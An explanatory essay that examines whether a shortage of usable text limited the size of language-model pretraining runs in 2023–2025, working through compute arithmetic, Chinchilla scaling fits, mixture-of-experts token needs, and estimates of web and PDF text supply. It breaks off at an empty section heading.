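# Did a shortage of text limit the size of language-model pretraining runs in 2023–2025?

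## What would it mean for text data to limit a training run?

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, they run trillions of words through a neural network and adjust it until it is good at predicting what comes next. In post-training, they turn the result into a usable product, such as an assistant that follows instructions or writes code. Until about September 2024, pretraining took roughly a hundred times as much computing as post-training for most models, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the growth of AI systems and produces most public estimates of their size.

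OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Over the next three years, the leading companies bought more and better chips, but most of their best models used only a little more computing than GPT-4. One proposed explanation is that developers were running out of text, since pretraining needs text and people have written a limited amount of it. But "running out" can mean several things, some of which would not make training runs smaller.

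### How to measure a run

Developers cut text into tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word on average. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its average error in doing so, on text outside the training set, is the loss, and lower is better. (A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.)

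The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. The usual rule for counting them comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice that, another 4. So:

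FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute. The rule leaves out computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, which is a small part of the total for large models. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their weights, so only the active parameters count, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains.

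Under the rule, a fixed stock of text does not by itself cap the size of a run, because the developer can always use more compute by adding parameters. But the added compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls steadily when parameters and text grow together, and that returns diminish when only one of them grows.

### Parameters, tokens and repeats

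For any fixed amount of compute, some split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss, and a run at that split is called compute-optimal. Kaplan and colleagues thought most new compute should go into parameters. By their figures, a developer with ten times the compute would want only about 1.8 times the text, so developers who followed their advice would have been far from running short.

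Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a very different answer. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule). DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the usual reference point, and developers had to plan for how much text a training run would need.

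Many developers deliberately depart from that ratio by overtraining, which means training a small model on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. This can save money overall because a small model costs less each time someone uses it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its openly released models, describes a 405-billion-parameter flagship trained close to the compute-optimal split and smaller models trained for much longer. A run can therefore use many tokens but relatively little compute.

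Token counts are also ambiguous about repetition. Unique tokens are the distinct text in a training set, counted once. Tokens processed are everything that passes through the model, including repeats, and one full pass through the set is an epoch. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule uses only tokens processed, so a developer can double the size of a run without adding new text. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly repeated text loses its value. In one experiment in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), training for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than training on 178 billion unique tokens. Developers also repeat some text more than the rest, which an average number of epochs for the whole set would hide. Meta, for example, gave extra weight to high-quality text in selected fields at the end of pretraining.

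### The runs that raise the question

| Model | Run size (FLOP) | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 2 × 10^25 | Estimated | Unconfirmed reports of chips, training time, parameters and tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed | Meta's own figure |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Estimated | Likely number of chips and length of run |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | about 3 to 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimated | Chips, training time and company statements |

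Meta's figure is the only disclosure among the four, and anyone can check it by multiplying 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders have to estimate GPT-4's compute from leaks. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow does this in two ways. One uses reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, and the other uses reports of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for three months at a third of their peak speed. Both give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is reassuring, though the reports may well come from the same leak. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, a label that allows for an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction.

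GPT-4.5's training compute is harder to estimate. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 at possibly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed for three and a half months. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25, about a fifth of that. But Epoch inferred this number from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average even for models whose training compute is public. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch preferred the evidence about hardware, estimating that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, that makes roughly 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the essay's higher figure looks like the better one. Grok 3 is less contentious, since Epoch's list puts it at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the estimate as high-precision.

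Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that pace, compute grows 56-fold in two and a half years, so GPT-4's successors would have reached a little over 10^27 FLOP by September 2025. That month, however, Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than 3 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-5 even used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training.

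The very largest runs came much closer to growing fivefold a year. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4, when growth at that rate would have produced a run about 22 times as large, and the estimates above make it 15 to 22 times as large. Growth had therefore not stopped across the board. xAI had enough text for a run of several times 10^26 FLOP, which counts against a limit just above GPT-4's scale. This doesn't explain why most of the best models stayed so far below the largest ones.

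### A test for whether text was the limit

Text limited a training run if the developer would have trained a larger model or trained for longer had it received much more text of the same quality, at no cost and with no delay. Otherwise, something else limited the run, even if the developer was worried about data at the time.

The test is about the size of the run, not the quality of the model. Muennighoff and colleagues define the data-constrained problem as choosing parameters N and tokens D to minimise loss, given that compute equals C and that the number of unique tokens does not exceed a budget D_C. Because C is fixed in advance, raising D_C can improve the model but cannot make the run bigger. A real developer also chooses C, up to what its chips allow, and weighs a larger run against other uses of those chips. If it were given more text for free, it might raise C, or it might just train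 a better model with the same compute. Text limited the run only if the developer would have raised C. The other case must be very common, since few developers would turn down good text, so a company's demand for data is weak evidence that text limited the size of its runs.

Compute that did not go into pretraining is also not enough to show that text limited a run. There was plenty of such compute by the end of 2025. The figure in Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, is per month at a single site. But a developer may value using its chips to serve customers or run experiments more than it values a larger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Meta used at most 16,000 of the 24,000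 chips in its cluster to pretrain Llama 3, but that alone does not show whether text had anything to do with it.

### Hard limits, soft limits and particular shortages

Under a hard limit, the answer to the test is clearly yes. The developer wants a larger run and has the chips for it, but trains a smaller one because it has no more text worth using. Adding parameters or training for another epoch on the same text would hardly lower the loss.

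A soft limit is weaker. A larger run still produces a better model, but with less improvement per FLOP than good fresh text would give. The developer may go ahead anyway or decide that the compute is worth more elsewhere, so the result of the test depends on what the alternatives were. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of limit. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose their value gradually, with useful gains up to about 16 epochs, and a commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* calls even 15 repetitions "only a soft cap". Because the loss is gradual, almost any slowdown is compatible with a soft limit, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. For a soft limit to explain small runs, the loss of return must have been large enough to change a developer's decision.

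Text may also have been plentiful overall while certain kinds were scarce. Meta's final mix for Llama 3 was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. In a run of 15.6 trillion tokens, that is about 3.9 trillion tokens of mathematics and reasoning and 2.7 trillion of code. The web does not supply text in these proportions, so Meta built classifiers to find pages with mathematics and code, and cut back on overrepresented subjects such as arts and entertainment. A developer might have little use for ten trillion more tokens of ordinary web text but still pay a great deal for one trillion tokens of worked proofs. In this case, "equally good text" in the test has to mean text of the scarce kind.

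Shortages of particular kinds of text are most extreme for individual languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that for most languages, the available text falls several orders of magnitude short of what a large model would need. A filtered web collection in Basque or Slovenian, for example, contains on the order of 100 million tokens. But one kind of text can partly substitute for another. When the same researchers mixed Python code into English training text, the effect was like doubling the number of tokens, even on tasks in ordinary language. A shortage of one kind of text limits the whole run only if the developer is unwilling to use more of the kinds that are plentiful.

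These possibilities lead to different expectations, set out here beside the case in which text did not matter to run size at all.

| | Hard limit | Soft limit | Shortage of certain kinds | Text not limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Level off near the usable stock | Keep rising, with more weak text in the mix | Rise overall, while the scarce kinds level off | Follow compute and the cost of serving the model |
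| Repetition | Many epochs over the whole set | A few epochs, mostly of the best sources | Heavy repeats of mathematics or code, few of web pages | Little, beyond some extra weight on good sources |
| Spending on data | High prices even for ordinary text in bulk | Mostly on filtering and improving text | Mostly on obtaining or generating the scarce kinds | Moderate, for the sake of quality |
| Later runs | Stay flat as chips arrive, until a new source of text appears | Grow, but more slowly than the supply of chips | Grow if the mix can shift or synthetic text fills the gap | Grow as chips arrive, without any new source of text |

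Spending is the weakest of these signs. Better text improves a model at any size of run, so a developer with ample text would still buy more of it. Repetition is more informative because it requires no new text. A developer that was truly short of text would repeat it early, so a large run with very little repetition is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on text. Token counts need to be read together with parameter counts, since overtraining can raise the token count of a model of any size. The size of later runs is probably the best evidence, although it arrives late and can be ambiguous. If runs grow once new chips are in place and the stock of text has barely changed, text had not limited the earlier runs. If a large new supply of synthetic text arrives along with the chips, the growth alone cannot show whether text had been the limit.

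## How many tokens does a run near 10^26 FLOP call for?

A compute-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But later experiments suggest higher ratios, and mixture-of-experts models seem to need still more text, so 45 or even 63 trillion tokens is also defensible. Whether a given stock of text is large enough may therefore depend on which estimate is used.

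### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a trained model with a formula that other researchers still use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers by training many models and fitting the formula to the results. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can know for certain which word comes next in a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of less than one epoch, so D counts only unrepeated tokens.

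Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, published corrected estimates:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974. Gopher used about the same compute but balanced the last two terms less evenly, so its total is higher, at about 2.00. It was four times as large, so its size term is only 0.050, but it was trained on so little text that its data term is 0.132.

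For a fixed amount of compute, the best split is the point at which moving a little more compute from parameters to tokens stops helping. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, with 6ND held constant, gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best D therefore grows in proportion to C^b, where C is compute and b = α/(α + β). If α and β are equal, b is 0.5, so parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, and their ratio stays the same at every scale.

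### An error that doubled the apparent need for text

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed compute at nine levels and varied the model's size to find the lowest loss at each. Both methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The third method, fitting the formula to all of their results, gave about 70.

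The gap between the estimates grows with the size of the run. In the original paper, the estimate from models of fixed sizes calls for 21.2 trillion tokens at 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, while the fitted formula calls for 43.5 trillion at 1.36 × 10^26. Readers could therefore reach very different conclusions about whether text was about to run out, depending on which estimate they used.

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI traced the conflict to a mistake in the fitting. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's charts, then fitted the formula again. The original team had averaged the errors over all data points instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the original lead authors confirmed the explanation. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical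 dataset in the study.

The corrected formula gives around 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two approaches. At 10^26 FLOP, it gives about 16 trillion tokens and a model of 1 trillion parameters. The original constants give about 39 trillion tokens, so a large part of the apparent need for text came from a fitting error.

### From compute to tokens

It is easier to compare different estimates by leaving the formula aside and working from the ratio of tokens to parameters, r. Since N = D/r, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/r, and therefore:

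D = √(C·r/6)

If C is 10^26 FLOP and r is 20 tokens per parameter, D is the square root of 3.3 × 10^26, or about 18 trillion tokens. The table gives D for other ratios, in trillions of tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, r is the number of tokens per active parameter.

| Run size (FLOP) | r = 20 | r = 40 | r = 120 | r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 (about GPT-4) | 8 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
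| 10^26 | 18 | 26 | 45 | 63 |
| 3 × 10^26 (perhaps GPT-4.5) | 32 | 45 | 77 | 110 |

The ratio of 20 comes from Chinchilla, and 40 is close to what Meta found for Llama 3. The two higher ratios are estimates for mixture-of-experts models in which one expert in 8 or one in 32 is active. The number of tokens grows with the square root of r, so errors in r have a limited effect. A twelvefold increase in the ratio, from 20 to 240, raises the number of tokens only about 3.5 times. The model shrinks by the same factor, from about 910 billion active parameters to 260 billion at 10^26 FLOP.

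### Why the ratio is uncertain

Nobody has searched for the best ratio of tokens to parameters at 10^26 FLOP, since that would take many runs of that size. Researchers instead measure it on small runs and extrapolate. If the best number of tokens D grows with compute C as C^b, then the ratio r grows as C^(2b − 1), so it rises slowly with compute if b is slightly above 0.5 and falls if b is slightly below.

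Published values of b fall both above and below 0.5. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* compares several, including values from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the American AI company Imbue. The table extrapolates each value to 10^26 FLOP for an ordinary dense model.

| Fit | Exponent b | Largest runs in the fit (FLOP) | Tokens at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 3 × 10^20 | about 13 trillion |
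| Chinchilla formula, corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.49 | about 3 × 10^21 | about 16 trillion |
| Chinchilla, without the formula | 0.50 to 0.51 | about 3 × 10^21 | 19 to 21 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 0.53 | 10^22 | about 28 trillion |
| Chinchilla formula, original constants | 0.54 | about 3 × 10^21 | about 39 trillion |
| Imbue | about 0.59 | 3 × 10^21 | about 55 trillion |

Even the largest of these test runs was 10,000 times smaller than 10^26 FLOP, and DeepSeek's were more than 300,000 times smaller. Over such distances, small errors add up. Starting from 3 × 10^21 FLOP, each 0.01 in the exponent changes the tokens needed at 10^26 by about 11%. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their exponent at 0.018, enough to move the answer by about 20% in either direction. (The original paper had reported a far narrower range. They calculated that such precision would have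 taken about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.)

Some of the spread is probably real, because the best ratio depends on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50 on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, but 0.47 on code from GitHub. DeepSeek's researchers found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Strict filtering leaves a developer with less text but may also reduce the amount a run needs, which complicates comparisons of supply and demand. Conversely, in *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the ratio may keep rising because average quality falls as datasets get larger.

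The formula itself could also be slightly wrong, which better fitting would not fix. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a bend in their data suggesting that the best models for very large runs are smaller than a straight extrapolation implies. If so, those runs would need more tokens than the Chinchilla estimates in the table. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a modified version. On one collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula had more than twice the modified version's error when predicting the effect of longer training, though the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions.

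### What Meta predicted for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* provides the best-documented use of such a fit on a large run. Meta trained models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best size at each level of compute and fitted a trend with an exponent of 0.53. It then extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest test runs. At that level, the trend called for a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter.

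Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 tokens per parameter. That is about 6% less text than the optimum from its own fit. The gap is much too small to suggest a shortage, because loss changes very little near the best split between parameters and tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the tokens and doubling the parameters of a 10^26 FLOP run would raise its loss by only about 0.1%. *Musings on Text Data Wall* adds that the curves in the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek papers seem to get slightly flatter as compute grows, which would make the exact ratio matter even less.

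Meta used the fit to choose the model's size, so that choice does not confirm that 41 was the right ratio. But the estimate is based on larger test runs than the others in the table, so it is a sensible starting point for dense models. Extrapolating it further gives about 28 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP and 49 trillion at 3 × 10^26.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need more text

Llama 3 405B is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Meta chose this design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one expert in 32 for each token.

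Extra experts change the balance between model size and text. They give the model more room to store what it learns, which lowers the loss from limited size, yet they add almost no computation per token. More of the compute budget can then go to tokens, so the best model has fewer active parameters and trains for longer.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple measured the effect in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) by training models with 0% to 98% of their experts inactive, at five levels of compute from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every level, the sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total size rose and the best number of active parameters fell. At equal compute, fewer active parameters must mean more tokens.

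Nesov takes two multiples from one of the paper's charts. A compute-optimal model would use about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one if one in 8 experts is active, and about 6 times as many if one in 32 is. He multiplies Llama 3's ratio of about 40 tokens per parameter by these to get 120 and 240.

Abnar and colleagues do not state these multiples in their text, but they publish a loss formula that includes sparsity, which allows a rough check. At 10^20 FLOP, minimising the loss under that formula gives multiples of about 2.4 for one expert in 8 and 3.3 for one in 32. The first is reasonably close to Nesov's figure, while the second is only a little over half of his. The formula is not very reliable, though. It explains 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it but only 68% in the sparsest models, which the researchers held back to test it.

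The two sets of multiples differ less when converted to tokens. At 10^26 FLOP, the formula's multiples give about 40 trillion tokens for a model that activates one expert in 8 and 47 trillion for one that activates one in 32, while Nesov's give 45 and 63 trillion. By both estimates, a sparse model needs considerably more text than a dense model trained at 40 tokens per parameter, which needs 26 trillion tokens.

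Two other papers support the direction of the effect. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends fewer active parameters and more training tokens as the number of experts rises. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compares dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on identical datasets and finds that, at any given compute budget, the best mixture-of-experts model uses less computation per token and trains on more data than the best dense model.

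It is unclear whether the multiples measured in small experiments hold at 10^26 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the compute of Apple's largest runs. *Towards Greater Leverage* finds exponents close to 0.5 for both kinds of model. If this holds at larger scales, the gap between them should stay about the same. But Abnar and colleagues found that the best number of active parameters fell more steeply with sparsity as compute grew, so the multiples could be higher for frontier models. Developers also have practical reasons not to make models as sparse as possible. Memory use and data movement between chips could both rise with sparsity, and the Apple experiments counted only FLOP.

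Nesov got 120 and 240 by multiplying a ratio from Meta's dense models by factors from much smaller runs on different data. Both are reasonable guesses, but 240 is the weaker one.

### Overtraining multiplies the demand again

All of these estimates assume that the developer wants the lowest loss for its training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who overtrain accept a higher loss to get a model that takes less compute to run. A model overtrained tenfold has ten times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Since D = √(C·r/6), overtraining tenfold with the same compute multiplies the number of tokens by √10, or about 3.2, and divides the number of parameters by the same factor.

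At 10^26 FLOP, a dense model with an optimal ratio of 40 would go from 26 to 82 trillion tokens and from about 650 billion to 200 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with an optimal ratio of 120 would go from 45 to about 140 trillion tokens, with only 120 billion active parameters. (Keeping the number of parameters fixed and training ten times as long would take ten times the tokens, but also ten times the compute.)

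A developer that could not find 140 trillion tokens could still use the same 10^26 FLOP by training a model with three times as many active parameters on 45 trillion tokens, though that model would cost more to run.

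## How much usable text was there?

In 2024 the public web held perhaps 100 trillion distinct tokens of text good enough for training, and possibly as few as 40 trillion. Epoch AI's better-known figure of 300 trillion is higher because it counts repeated use of the same text. All of these numbers are rough because nobody has a complete copy of the web and developers disagree about which text is worth keeping.

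### From web pages to tokens

The usual starting point is an estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the team at Epoch AI rewrote in 2024. The new version begins with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. To estimate its size, the researchers took 100 words, measured the share of pages containing each one in a large sample of the web, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

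The text per page comes from Common Crawl, a free archive that has copied web pages since 2007 and supplies most public training sets. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. So:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper gives 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The difference probably arises because the researchers simulated the inputs over their whole ranges, which are lopsided. For instance, bytes per token could be from 2 to 5, a range that can raise the token count more than it can lower it.

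The number of pages is the weakest input. The researchers used Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words. With the search page's numbers, the estimate would have been nearer 250 trillion.

Common Crawl has 75 billion unique addresses, or about 130 trillion tokens by the same arithmetic. At the other extreme, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including text behind logins, has 3,100 trillion. They used large platforms' user statistics to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, then scaled this down for earlier years, when fewer people were online, and added up the yearly totals.

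The researchers estimated that the indexed web grows by 0% to 10% a year, and the size of Google's index showed no clear trend over a decade. A developer planning a run in 2025 therefore had little more public text available than one planning a run in 2022.

### From raw text to "effective" tokens

Much of the web is spam, menus and lists of keywords, so the researchers adjusted for quality. They judged that a developer could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. They based this informed guess on two sets of experiments. In one, Marion and colleagues got the best results by keeping about 10% of the original Common Crawl text. For 510 trillion tokens, the range is 51 to 204 trillion, with a geometric mean of about 100 trillion.

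The researchers then multiplied the remainder to allow for several epochs of training. They took a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times from the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, but cut the upper end to 5 because reaching 15 would need a very wasteful number of epochs. Epoch AI summarises the result as 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes repeats, so a developer could not collect that many tokens and then train on them for four epochs. It is comparable with the number of tokens processed in a run. Dividing it by the allowance for repeats, which Epoch AI's summary puts at 2 to 5, gives 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens.

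Even this figure may be too high, because the calculation starts from the number of pages and doesn't seem to adjust separately for the same text appearing at different addresses. Such duplicates, including mirrors, reposted articles and standard licences, are common on the web.

### Why the estimate rose from 10 trillion

Epoch AI's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), was much lower. It estimated high-quality text separately, at only about 10 trillion tokens, and predicted that this supply would run out before 2026. The estimate was low because the paper assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, and curated material is limited.

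In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested whether curation was necessary. They built RefinedWeb from Common Crawl alone, using simple rules and strict removal of duplicates, and left out Wikipedia and other well-known good sources. They then trained models of the same design on different datasets. With 3 billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens, the model trained on RefinedWeb averaged 59.8% on six tasks, while the one trained on The Pile, a popular mix of books, papers, forums and code with some web text, averaged 57.9%.

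The processing accounted for the difference. Models trained on raw English web text scored 57.4%. Filtering the text raised the score to 58.2%, and removing duplicates raised it to 59.8%. The team later used the method for its Falcon models. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), web text made up 84% of a training mix of 3.5 trillion tokens.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) replaced a third of several web datasets with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. This improved models trained on weaker web data, such as C4, but lowered the average score of models trained on the best-filtered web data from 31.1 to 29.9.

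Epoch AI says the finding about web text raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and allowing for repeats raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these changes would raise an estimate of 10 trillion to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the increase.

The revision is reasonable for general text, but there is less evidence for it in specialised subjects. These comparisons used small models and mostly tested common sense, reading and general knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker at mathematics and code, and they added datasets for both before training their largest model.

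### What people extracted from Common Crawl

Several teams have published training sets with a record of what they threw away, which lets us test the estimates. For RefinedWeb, keeping only English pages and dropping unwanted sites left 48% of Common Crawl's documents. Quality rules reduced this to 23%, and removing duplicates roughly halved the remaining text, leaving about 5 trillion tokens.

In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues started from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, each a separate pass over part of the web. Basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens of English. Removing duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and further filtering rules left the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb. The last set of rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

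FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens include a lot of repeated text, because Common Crawl visited many pages more than once. When the researchers removed duplicates across all the snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained. To their surprise, this hardly improved the model. In one old snapshot, the remaining text was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that reappear in later crawls seem to be better than pages that vanish. The researchers therefore kept the repeats.

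Filtering for educational value had a much larger effect. The researchers used a language model to grade 460,000 pages, trained a small classifier to predict those grades, and kept the pages that the classifier scored at least 3 out of 5. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, released as FineWeb-Edu. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, the new set raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

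Li and colleagues began with an even larger pool of 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents, covering everything in Common Crawl before 2023. They applied RefinedWeb's rules, removed duplicates and used a classifier to select the top 10% of what was left. The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this set, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

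Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia later tried to recover some of the text these filters had discarded, in *Nemotron-CC* (2024). On 13 snapshots, changing the tool that extracts text from web pages increased the yield from 994 billion to 1,380 billion tokens, and dropping the usual quality rules increased it to 1,804 billion. The amount of text that a classifier rated as high-quality rose from 80 billion to 127 billion tokens. *Dripper* (2025) also found, in a test with 1-billion-parameter models, that better extraction could help a model as much as strict filtering. *Nemotron-CC* combined three classifiers, since each one missed most of the good text, and kept pages of all grades. The resulting dataset has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of original English text and 1.9 trillion tokens that a model rewrote from it.

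The table compares these corpora, with sizes in trillions of tokens. The distinct-text counts for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline are estimates by Su and colleagues. They also trained 8-billion-parameter models on four of the corpora, each model for a trillion tokens and with the same additional sources.

| Corpus | Total tokens | Distinct original tokens | MMLU in the Nvidia test |
|---|---|---|---|
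| RefinedWeb | about 5 | about 5 | Not tested |
| FineWeb | 15 | about 4, before the last filters | Not tested |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 0.2 | 42.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4 | 53.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 1.1 | 0.6 | 59.0% |

Three teams using different methods each got 4 to 5 trillion distinct tokens of English from Common Crawl. That is a little less than the Epoch estimate implies. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so its 130 trillion raw tokens should include about 59 trillion in English. Keeping 10% to 40% of those would leave 6 to 23 trillion.

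The indexed web has about 3.9 times as much raw text as Common Crawl. If all of it, in every language, yielded usable text at the rate Nvidia got from the English part of Common Crawl, there would be about 38 trillion distinct usable tokens (4.4 × 3.9 ÷ 0.45). Training on them two to five times would give 75 to 190 trillion effective tokens, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. This is a rough check, because the pages Common Crawl missed could be better or worse than those it has, but it suggests that Epoch AI's central estimate of 300 trillion is generous.

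### Text from PDFs

Newer Common Crawl snapshots have added little original text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes over 2.5 trillion new tokens from Common Crawl, but a model produced 2.1 trillion of these by rewriting existing pages. The remaining 0.4 trillion or so came from three new snapshots and from pages that a model had translated into English.

PDF files have added much more text. FinePDFs, a collection described in *EngGPT2* (2026), has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages. Its documents average about 6,300 tokens, more than three times as many as a typical web page. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, puts the PDF text in one open pool of training data at about 4.3 trillion tokens.

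Most of this PDF text already existed in 2023, but it was hard to include in the usual corpora. Until March 2025, Common Crawl stored only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. In a 2021 crawl that Foppiano studied, this cut off 23% of the PDFs, and those files held 63% of the text. A truncated PDF is often unreadable. Two common tools recovered only 1.4% and 11.4% of the text in the truncated files. FinePDFs had to download such files again from the original websites, and succeeded for just over half. The current limit of five mebibytes would still have cut off files holding 30% of the PDF text in the 2021 crawl.

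PDFs also supply specialised text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes processing tens of millions of them, in fields such as medicine, law and science, because good text of this kind was scarce on the open web.

### Blocked, private and spoken text

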